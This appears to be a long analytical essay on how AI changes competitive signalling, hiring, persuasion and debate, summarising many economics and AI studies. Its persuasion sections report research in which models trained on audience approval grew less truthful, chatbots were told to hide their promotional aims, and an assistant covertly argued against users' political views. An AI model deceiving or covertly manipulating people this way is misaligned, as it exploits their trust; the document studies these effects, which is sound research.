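In Tullock's model, effort wins the prize but the audience learns nothing from it. An employer, however, may learn something from how much trouble a job applicant took. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that an action can reveal ability even if it has no other use, provided that it is easier for able people than for others. Economists call such an action a signal. For example, a good programmer can read a job advertisement and quickly explain how to do the work, while a bad one would need much longer to write something equally convincing and may not find it worth the trouble.

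Frankel and Kartik ask how much of the benefit of being seen as able is offset by the cost of getting that recognition. The reward for being seen as having ability *θ* is *s*·*θ*^β, where *s* is the size of the stakes, so a 1% increase in ability raises the reward by about β%. A letter of difficulty *D* has a cost of *D*·*θ*^(−σ), so a 1% increase in ability lowers the cost of the same letter by about σ%.

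Suppose that more able people write better letters and that employers can tell exactly how able each applicant is. This can last only if nobody gains by writing the letter of someone slightly more able. For a person of ability *θ*, passing as slightly better brings in *s*·β·*θ*^(β−1) per unit of ability. The extra cost has to match it, so the difficulty of letters must rise with ability at the rate *s*·β·*θ*^(β+σ−1). Adding this up from zero ability gives

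*D* = *s*·β/(β + σ)·*θ*^(β+σ)

Multiplying by *θ*^(−σ) gives what this person actually pays, *s*·β/(β + σ)·*θ*^β. The reward is *s*·*θ*^β, so the waste ratio is

β/(β + σ)

The stakes and the general difficulty of writing letters both cancel out. If AI made letters ten times easier for everyone to write, applicants would write more elaborate ones until they were putting in as much effort as before. Whether people get tired doesn't matter in this model, though it did in Tullock's.

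AI can still change the waste ratio by helping some people more than others. When β and σ are both 1, someone twice as able spends half as much on the same letter, and the waste ratio is 50%. If AI helps weak applicants most, so that σ falls to 0.25 while β stays at 1, the person who is twice as able spends about 84% as much. Weaker applicants then have much more reason to imitate more able ones, who have to do more to set themselves apart, and the waste ratio rises to 80%. Suppose an applicant would earn 100 if employers knew how able she was. She keeps 50 of it when σ is 1 and 20 when σ is 0.25.

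More competition also raises the waste ratio. When *N* candidates with evenly spread abilities compete for one job and σ is 1, the ratio is (*N* − 1)/*N*, the same as in Tullock's contest. With ten candidates it is 90%, and it rises to 97% if σ falls to 0.25.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. Ability and difficulty affect the effort a letter takes by multiplication, β and σ are the same for everybody, only ability makes letters easier for some people than for others, and the letters are useless. Frankel and Kartik don't think real markets fit these assumptions exactly, but they show that the formula can still give a range. For example, if β is 2 and σ is between 1 and 3, people waste between 40% and 67% of the benefit.

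They also assume that letters continue to separate people by ability, which becomes less plausible as σ shrinks. The waste ratio approaches 100% as σ approaches zero. But at zero, a letter takes everyone the same effort, so employers can't use it to judge ability. They should then ignore letters, and applicants should stop putting effort into them. AI could therefore make signalling more and more wasteful until it collapses and both the waste and the information disappear.

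Whether the collapse is a loss depends on how useful the information was. Frankel and Kartik consider a labour market in which firms invest more in workers they believe to be able. When β is 2, signalling is worth the effort only if the standard deviation of ability divided by its mean is greater than √(2/σ). That threshold is 1 when σ is 2 and 2 when σ is 0.5. As able workers lose their advantage in the effort a letter takes, ability has to vary more among workers for the letters to be worth writing.

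### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com provides an unusually good test of these ideas. Employers post short jobs there, and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal, much like a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes the proposal for them. Employers can't see who has used the button.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they received. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and the site's click records to measure how long applicants took between opening an advertisement and applying. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped a freelancer as much as lowering the price by $25.67. From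 March 2024, it helped as much as lowering the price by $14.85.

Employers had good reason to care about proposals at first. Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote better-fitting proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals written with the button scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. But among those written with the button, the ones that took longer scored lower, and across the market a high score no longer predicted a good result. The time a freelancer spent still predicted a good result, but employers can't see how long an application took.

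After ChatGPT's release, applications per job rose from 28.9 to 62.7, while the average time spent on each fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes. Multiplying these figures suggests that the total time freelancers spent applying for each job rose from about 43 minutes to about 68. This is a rough estimate, because many applications have no usable timing and the later times come only from 2024, but it gives no sign that easier writing saved applicants time overall. Proposals also got longer, so reading every proposal for a job would have meant reading about 6,900 words, up from 2,600. Instead, Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12 but a smaller share of the total.

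AI may not have caused all of the extra applications. Freelancers in the sample applied for 12.8 jobs on average, up from 10.4, but most of the increase in applications came from a larger number of freelancers. Some may have joined because applying had become easy, and others because they needed work.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. It uses 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023 to compare freelancers with and without access to the button, before and after it appeared. Access improved how well proposals fit the job by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the button improved it by 1.31. The benefit of access was about half as large for freelancers whose earlier proposals showed one standard deviation more skill. This levelling would reduce σ, at least if better proposal writers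 also tend to be better at the job.

After the button appeared, the link between a well-fitting proposal and a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link with getting the job disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before adjusted more than those who hadn't, which suggests that people who knew what proposals used to look like noticed the change.

Freelancers who didn't use the button lost out too. The link between their proposals and callbacks weakened by 36%, compared with 70% for proposals written with the button. Some of them may have used ChatGPT instead, which the site can't record. But if a freelancer still wrote every word personally, employers trusted the proposal less because of what other people were doing, which is a direct positional externality.

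Having the button may have raised a freelancer's chance of a callback by about 5%, though Cui and colleagues warn that this result is fragile. The share of jobs that employers filled did not visibly change, so any job a freelancer won because of the button would probably have gone to another freelancer otherwise.

Cui and colleagues also saw no large jump in the number of applications. They suggest this may be because Freelancer.com limits members to 6 a month on the free plan and 100 on the cheapest plan that included the button. Their study covers only the first five months after the launch, so it doesn't contradict the long-term increase that Galdin and Silbert recorded.

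The two studies seem to disagree about how much harm the loss of the signal does. Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals took no effort to write and gave employers no information. Employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Freelancers as a group were 4% worse off even though they no longer spent any time on proposals, while employers gained slightly because lower wages made up for worse workers. The total benefit to both sides fell by 1%, which suggests that the old proposals in this market were worth slightly more than the effort of writing them.

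Cui and colleagues, in contrast, found no change in wages, hiring or the share of jobs completed. One explanation is that employers in the real market still got some information from proposals, whereas the simulated ones got none. Another is that the share of jobs completed doesn't distinguish good work from mediocre work.

### Where the competition goes next

Employers on Freelancer.com responded by paying more attention to reputation. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which the site calculates from past work and reviews, became 22% stronger. This looks like an improvement in some ways, because freelancers earn a reputation by doing jobs that somebody wanted done, while the effort they put into an elaborate letter is wasted.

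But reputation is a poor substitute in other ways. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about an applicant, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Newcomers have no reputation and can't easily get one without a first job. In the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of freelancers had never been hired on the site when they applied.

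In theory, this retreat to track records could go much further. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who can see applicants' credentials and work history but must judge their other qualities from materials the applicants can embellish. Some applicants are much better at embellishing than others, and this skill has nothing to do with the job. As the differences in this skill grow, the best policy for employers and applicants together approaches ignoring the materials and hiring on credentials and history alone, however the materials are scored. Qian and Yu also describe work by Ashlagi and colleagues, in which a firm that relies more on experience may turn away inexperienced people who would have been good at the job.

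Employers may keep asking for application letters even when the letters have become useless. Qian and Yu point out that an employer who cares only about getting good workers is indifferent between two hiring rules that select the same people, even if one makes everyone write a demanding application. The applicants do that work, and in the worst case the effort can offset nearly the whole value of getting the job. Qian and Yu propose hiring applicants with strong records directly and asking only some of the others for materials, as a second chance. They assume that skill at embellishment is unrelated to hidden ability, which may be wrong if AI helps the weakest applicants most.

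Outside Freelancer.com, the evidence from 2026 comes mostly from companies with something to sell. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post from a business that checks CVs, cites figures from the software company Workday. The median filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier, and 84% of job seekers said they had used AI. LinkedIn's chief executive said that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Both sources report rising volume, but their figures can't show how much of the rise is due to AI and how much to a weak job market.

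It is less clear whether hiring has slowed. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that hiring takes longer than it used to, but in the Workday figures the time to fill a job has hardly changed, at about 60 days. Applicants may be worse off in other ways. In a survey by the company Employment Hero, 44% of workers said that an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search (Edmunds, 2026, *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*). The company's New Zealand manager partly blamed the large number of applications.

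Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described a feedback loop in which applicants use AI to apply for more jobs and recruiters turn to AI to cope. Recruiters also rely on gut feeling to reject applications that seem artificial, and some had become suspicious of CVs that matched the job description too well. Employers on Freelancer.com used to reward close matches, but applicants who are an excellent fit may now have to hide how well they match the job.

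If employers have AI read applications, applicants can compete over which model writes them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) had several models write cover letters from candidates' CVs, and found that the evaluators' preference didn't depend on how good the candidate was. Choosing the right model requires no ability at the job, only knowledge of which one the employer's system favors and perhaps a subscription. The advantage disappears once every applicant knows which model to use, and they have to look for a new one.

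Tests are more promising, at least if applicants can't use AI to pass them. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models a case where AI lets students of medium potential produce as many papers as the best students without understanding the subject, and recruiters use a test to tell them apart. How well this works depends on how often people without understanding fail. Suppose 10 applicants understand their work and pass the test, while 40 others with equally strong CVs don't understand theirs. If 80% of the 40 fail, 8 get through, so only 10 of the 18 who pass understand their work. If 95% fail, 2 get through, and 10 of the 12 who pass understand their work.

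But tests and interviews often take applicants much more time than a letter did. *Better Together* (2025) reports that when an employer required applicants to do a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI, 75% dropped out. It also cites a trial with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which a compulsory AI interview reduced the share who continued by about 53%. The interview deterred women and the most qualified applicants most. A good signal burdens able people less than others, but this one seems to have burdened them more, perhaps because they had other offers.

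Competition for doctoral places shows why finding a better signal may not be enough. Many people who want an economics PhD first spend a year or more as a professor's research assistant, often for less pay than they could earn elsewhere, hoping for a strong recommendation letter. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models what happens when AI raises the productivity of all these assistants equally. More of them produce strong work, but universities don't offer more places. If 20 assistants with strong records used to compete for 10 places and now 40 do, a strong record gives each of them a 25% chance instead of 50%. Assistants can end up worse off even though they all get more done.

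Wang also describes "effort laundering", in which an assistant uses AI to produce polished routine work without much thought, and the professor can no longer judge effort or talent from the result. In the model, professors who care about their reputations respond by basing recommendations on original ideas and on work they can watch. That could make the letters more reliable, and the competition more useful if assistants spend their time on ideas instead of polishing tables. But Wang's paper contains no data on whether this is happening, and watching people work also takes up professors' time. With 40 good candidates for 10 places, 30 will still miss out, and each candidate has a reason to do more of whatever professors now look for.

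## Persuasion: when rival messages inform and when they cancel out

A persuasive message can teach people something, and it can move their choice from one rival to another. Many messages do both. When a shop's assistant truthfully tells a light sleeper that a kettle is quiet, the message informs the customer and can also win a sale from a rival, but only the gain over the rival is positional.

### Informative and combative advertising

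Economists were arguing about whether rival advertisements inform buyers or cancel each other out long before chatbots existed. In *Industry and Trade* (1919), Alfred Marshall contrasted constructive advertising, which tells people about goods they might want, with combative advertising, which repeats a brand's name until they pick it over a similar brand. Cigarette advertising became the usual example of the combative kind, because much of it seemed to move smokers between brands. Defenders of advertising replied that it helps people find lower prices. In 1972 the economist Lee Benham found that Americans paid more for glasses in states that restricted advertising by opticians.

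The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that even an advertisement with no content can be informative. A company recovers the cost of an expensive campaign only if customers like the product enough to buy it again, so the expense is a sign of quality. AI weakens this argument because a message that costs almost nothing is weak evidence that the sender is confident in its product.

The answer to the dispute depends on the product, and sales figures can't settle it, as with the kettles. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured both what people chose and how much they valued it. Participants chose a book from a selection that included sponsored ones. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the sponsored books, about 54.5% of people chose one. When they also told it to hide this aim, 40.7% did. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead.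 Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on how they had shopped, but these differences could be due to chance.

The chatbot changed which books people picked, but they don't seem to have valued their choices any more or less. This resembles the case in which the rival shop's kettle was just as quiet. But a $1 offer is a crude measure and could miss a modest change in how much people liked their books.

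### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the strength of the trait. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

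| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans had a fair chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the average for AI.

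In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI doesn't have this effect in every conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or human adviser, or had no adviser. They found the AI advisers more convincing than the human ones, but the three groups made similar donations. The AI in this experiment was an adviser, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed theirs to raise money. This difference suggests that an AI's effect depends a lot on what its owner tells it to do. The similar donations also suggest that people's ratings of how convincing a message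 is are a poor guide to its effect.

The model a campaign uses also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models released in 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. A conversation with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In the second experiment, the average effect was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4.

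Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 to rely on information, its effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. The same instruction raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of around 3 to 5 points, but a campaign that copied a rival's prompt while using a different model might make its own assistant less persuasive.

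### More claims, true or false

The debaters matched AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of its replies. Without those limits, AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

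The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the persuaders changed opinions. An AI persuader is therefore like a company in Tullock's contest that can suddenly send messages for a tenth of the price. Its rival can do the same, and the audience then has twice as much to read.

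Findings differ on whether facts are what persuade people. Chen and colleagues had an AI rate 4,790 conversations and found no link between how much opinions changed and the use of sources and numbers. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest link to opinion change. But people who are already changing their minds may invite such suggestions, so this doesn't show that the suggestions persuaded them. The speed limit is better evidence because the researchers imposed it at random, although it changed speed, length and the number of claims at once.

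*Just the Facts* (2026) tested different versions of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories to see which features made it persuasive. A version that supplied relevant facts without trying to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Roughly halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. Only a version that was not allowed to use evidence and reasoned counterargument was clearly weaker. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts in such experiments may make a model worse in other ways, but that would not easily explain why the version that gave only facts worked so well.

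False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so a race to persuade won't necessarily leave people better informed, even if facts persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were similarly associated with changes of opinion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up.

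An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that when additional training makes a model more persuasive, its claims tend to become less accurate. This can happen even if the developer doesn't want it to. If the developer rewards a model for changing minds with as many claims as possible, and listeners can't tell which are true, the reward does nothing to keep the claims accurate.

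Campaigns also want people to act, and facts may be less useful for that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI increased petition signing by more than 10 percentage points. But the methods that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. Prompting the AI to give information about the issue was among the best methods for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. A campaign that tunes its AI for signatures may therefore drop much of the information that could have helped its audience.

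### Training on what audiences prefer

El and Zou tested whether competing for an audience's approval makes models less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to these sources.

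For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people commented on both and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty from short biographies. The paper's example biographies are of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou then trained the models by two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the researchers discard the other version. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Unlike a vote, a comment can show which part of a pitch people liked.

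To look for harmful effects, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question, or probe, about each message. The table shows how often the answer was yes, averaged over three runs.

| Probe | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
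| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The paper emphasizes relative increases, which sound more alarming than the absolute changes. A rise from 0.91% to 1.27% is an increase of about 40%, but for 1,024 products it means roughly 13 misleading pitches instead of 9. The largest relative increase, 189%, was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell with both methods.

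The probes also measure less than their labels suggest. The disinformation probe checks only whether a message contains numbers or other quantitative claims that are missing from the source. It would flag an invented death toll, but it would also flag a true statistic that the source lacks, and it would miss a lie that makes no quantitative claim. The populism probe checks for charged language such as "fight for the people", which an honest politician might use.

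In the sales task, larger gains in sales came with smaller increases in misrepresentation, the opposite of what we would expect if misleading pitches won customers. Llama gained most from rejection fine-tuning, beating its untrained version in 56.3% of choices, and its misrepresentation rose by only 0.13 percentage points. Qwen gained almost nothing from the same method, yet its misrepresentation rose by 0.52 points, the largest increase of the four. The social media results fit the expectation better, because Qwen gained more approval than Llama and only Qwen's disinformation rose. Both patterns are weak evidence because each rests on only two models trained in two ways.

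The paper's abstract makes the link between higher sales and deceptive marketing look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure matches Llama after rejection fine-tuning, while the deception figure comes from Llama after text feedback.

El and Zou repeated the work with a simulated audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change overall, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

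The researchers also tested one of the trained models on real people. Thirty-eight participants saw pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. Each person made up to 25 choices, so this is weaker evidence than 925 choices by different people. The test shows that approval from simulated customers carries over to human ones, but not whether people noticed false claims or would have been happy with what they bought.

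In these experiments, each model learned from comparisons between its own drafts and then competed against an earlier version of itself, so no rival responded to it. The results suggest that selecting for approval can make a model slightly less truthful in a single round of training, even when it is instructed to be truthful. A real race would apply that pressure repeatedly, and nobody knows whether these small declines in truthfulness would accumulate or whether customers who felt cheated would start to resist.

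### Getting people to listen

Most experiments on persuasion pay people to have a conversation, whereas a campaign has to find its own listeners. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of doing so in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements for a political chatbot, and 55 people talked to it. With computing included, each conversation cost $3.68. Their survey experiment suggested that a conversation still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month, which gives a cost of about $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people $1 to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through the survey site Prolific lowered it to $48.

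The researchers estimated that conventional video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter. They assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, where people pay less attention, but that a chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

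The models in that study were also weaker than today's. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per voter, but it wouldn't persuade people who never start a conversation. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues offered payment, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them said at least two things to the chatbot.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade its users without recruiting anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant for everyday use and tested it on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation with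 a chatbot that openly argued against their view moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that these shifts would have changed about 1% and 21% of votes, respectively, in a ballot on the question.

The quiet method failed mainly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for a general assistant that has to stay inconspicuous, but it is less reassuring about a sales assistant, because shoppers already want to talk about the product.

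Persuasion also wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, and AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wanted to keep its advantage would have to talk to the same people again, and it would have good reason to save its money for the last weeks before a vote, when its opponents would also be spending theirs.

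Rivals might hold back from using AI to persuade people if people punished them for it, but people seem to mind a chatbot's intent to persuade more than the fact that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which labeling the chatbot as AI made almost no difference to how much it persuaded them. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale and made it seem less warm and more manipulative. Chen, Kalla and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human.

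*Just the Facts* found a smaller penalty. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory weakened the AI's effect by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The estimate was imprecise enough that the true penalty could be about 6 points, so the two studies may not disagree.

These experiments measured changes of opinion, not what people thought of a campaign that had used AI on them, and a campaign might persuade people but lose their goodwill. Still, a disclosure penalty of this size gives each campaign a reason to hide its aims. If only one campaign disclosed its aims, it would lose several points while its opponent lost nothing. If both had to disclose, both would lose some persuasive power but neither would fall behind.

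### Why rivalry could help the audience

Courts have long relied on the idea that opposing advocates bring out the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, worked out conditions under which this should happen. In their theory, persuaders can choose which evidence to produce but can't falsify it, and the listener draws the correct conclusions from it.

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that shop A's kettle would suit her better than shop B's. She will buy A's kettle if that chance reaches 50%. Shop A can run any test it likes, but it must publish the result, and the shopper knows how the test works.

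An accurate test would win A the sale 30% of the time. A can do better with a test that always favours its kettle when the kettle is better and also favours it in three out of seven cases when it is worse. The test then comes out in A's favour 60% of the time, of which half are cases where A's kettle really is better:

0.3 + (3/7) × 0.7 = 0.6

After a favourable result, the shopper is exactly 50% sure that A's kettle is better, so she buys it. Her choice is reasonable, because she has taken the test's bias into account. But overall she ends up with the wrong kettle 30% of the time, as often as if she had bought B's without any test. A's persuasion has therefore won it sales without helping her choose better.

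Now suppose that B can publish tests too. If the shopper is at least 50% sure that A's kettle is better, but not certain, B gains by adding a test that may put her off. If she is less than 50% sure but thinks A's kettle might be better, A gains by adding a test that may win her back. One of the shops can gain from another test until she is certain, so in equilibrium she learns which kettle is better and always buys it. A sells to her 30% of the time instead of 60%, because she no longer makes the wrong choice that she used to make in 30% of cases.

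A persuader can add to what the listener knows but can't take away what a rival has revealed. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found some support for this in the laboratory, where two competing persuaders, taking turns, revealed more information in total than one persuader did.

The theory applies only if the shops want opposite things. If both sell kettles that break after a year, neither gains by mentioning it, so competition won't reveal it. The tests must also be free, and each shop must be able to produce any evidence that would help it. In the published version, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) say that the effect of competition is "ambiguous in general" and depends on what evidence each persuader can produce. Even when persuaders can produce any evidence, more competition can leave the listener worse off.

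The premise that persuaders can't lie is the hardest to accept for AI. A false claim can undo what a rival has revealed, because a shopper who hears that the test was rigged may stop believing its result. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people can hardly tell when a persuader's claims are false. The theory also assumes that the listener has unlimited patience, but a real listener may stop listening long before either shop runs out of evidence.

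*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends the theory to a user who consults several AI systems, each with goals that differ from hers. Its main condition is that her goals lie approximately within the "convex hull" of theirs, meaning that some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to her own. For example, suppose she cares equally about the price and comfort of a holiday, while one system aims only for a low price and another only for comfort. An equally weighted average of the two systems' goals then matches hers, even though neither system shares them.

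Under this condition, the paper proves that a user who would learn her best choice from a perfectly aligned AI can do just as well with the competing ones. Under a somewhat weaker condition, she does nearly as well even if she isn't strategic and sometimes chooses the worse option by mistake. She can also do nearly as well by trying all the systems for a while and then keeping the best. In the paper's simulations of this last case, competition reliably helped the user when the condition approximately held.

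More variety among AI systems makes the condition easier to meet, but it doesn't help with a bias they all share. If every travel adviser earns a commission and wants the traveler to spend more, no mixture of their goals removes that bias. Trying several systems and keeping the best also requires her to know which one served her best, and the people whose agents struck worse deals in Anthropic's market didn't notice.

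### Hearing both sides

The simplest guess about opposing persuaders is that their effects subtract. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI moved opinion by about 14 points and elite debaters by about 8. On that guess, two campaigns that both used debaters would cancel each other out. If one switched to AI, it would gain about 6 points. If the other followed, they would be level again, but the voter would have sat through two conversations with far more claims in them.

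If both sides use the same AI, its supplier may gain more than either of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppliers already set some limits. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on campaign speeches, the company's system rejected the job, though it accepted their sales pitches and social media posts.

However, the idea that rival messages subtract from each other is only a guess. In two experiments on factual questions, people who heard both sides became more accurate, which couldn't have happened if the arguments had simply cancelled out. The experiments were designed to test whether debates between AI systems could help people supervise AI, but the set-up resembles two rival persuaders addressing a customer.

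Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and took questions. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard both sides, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard only one.

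The single adviser was more persuasive when it was right. It changed 75% of the mistaken answers it argued against and 51% of the correct ones. But people started out right more often than wrong, so the adviser caused more mistakes (71) than it corrected (62).

Adding an opposing adviser reduced how often people with mainstream views were talked out of a correct answer, from 22.9% of all sessions to 8.6%. The benefit for sceptics was smaller and could have been due to chance. GPT-4o also had reference sources and had to cite them, which might not be true of a sales assistant.

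Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean. Still, the result is in the same direction as Rahman and colleagues'.

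Making both sides more persuasive can even help the judge. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges became more accurate when researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Those debaters could see a text that the judge could not, so they had information to reveal. In other work that Carro and colleagues cite, debaters trained against a weak AI judge also learned to exploit its mistakes.

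No experiment yet seems to have had AI systems argue opposite sides of a political question to the same voters. The closest is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people. Of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. Balance therefore seems to offset some of the effect of a one-sided argument. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, and a single balanced chatbot differs from two opposing ones that are each trying to persuade.

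Debates over values may also work differently from debates over facts. A factual question about COVID-19 has a correct answer, so an opponent can expose a mistake by citing evidence. If two campaigns disagree about how much a country owes to immigrants, there may be no mistake to expose. Voters who hear both campaigns could come to understand the two positions better, or they could return to their original opinion without having learned anything.

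Some audiences will soon consist of AI systems. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. In groups of identical AI judges, those in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. Competition between two shops may therefore protect a shopper less if she sends one AI agent to hear both pitches than if she listens herself.

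## Negotiation: taking a larger share and enlarging what is shared

Unlike rival sales assistants, which compete for a shopper who could buy from either, the two sides in a negotiation need each other's agreement even as they compete. An AI agent can therefore help its user either by winning a larger share, which leaves less for the other side, or by enlarging what the two sides share, which need not leave the other side worse off.

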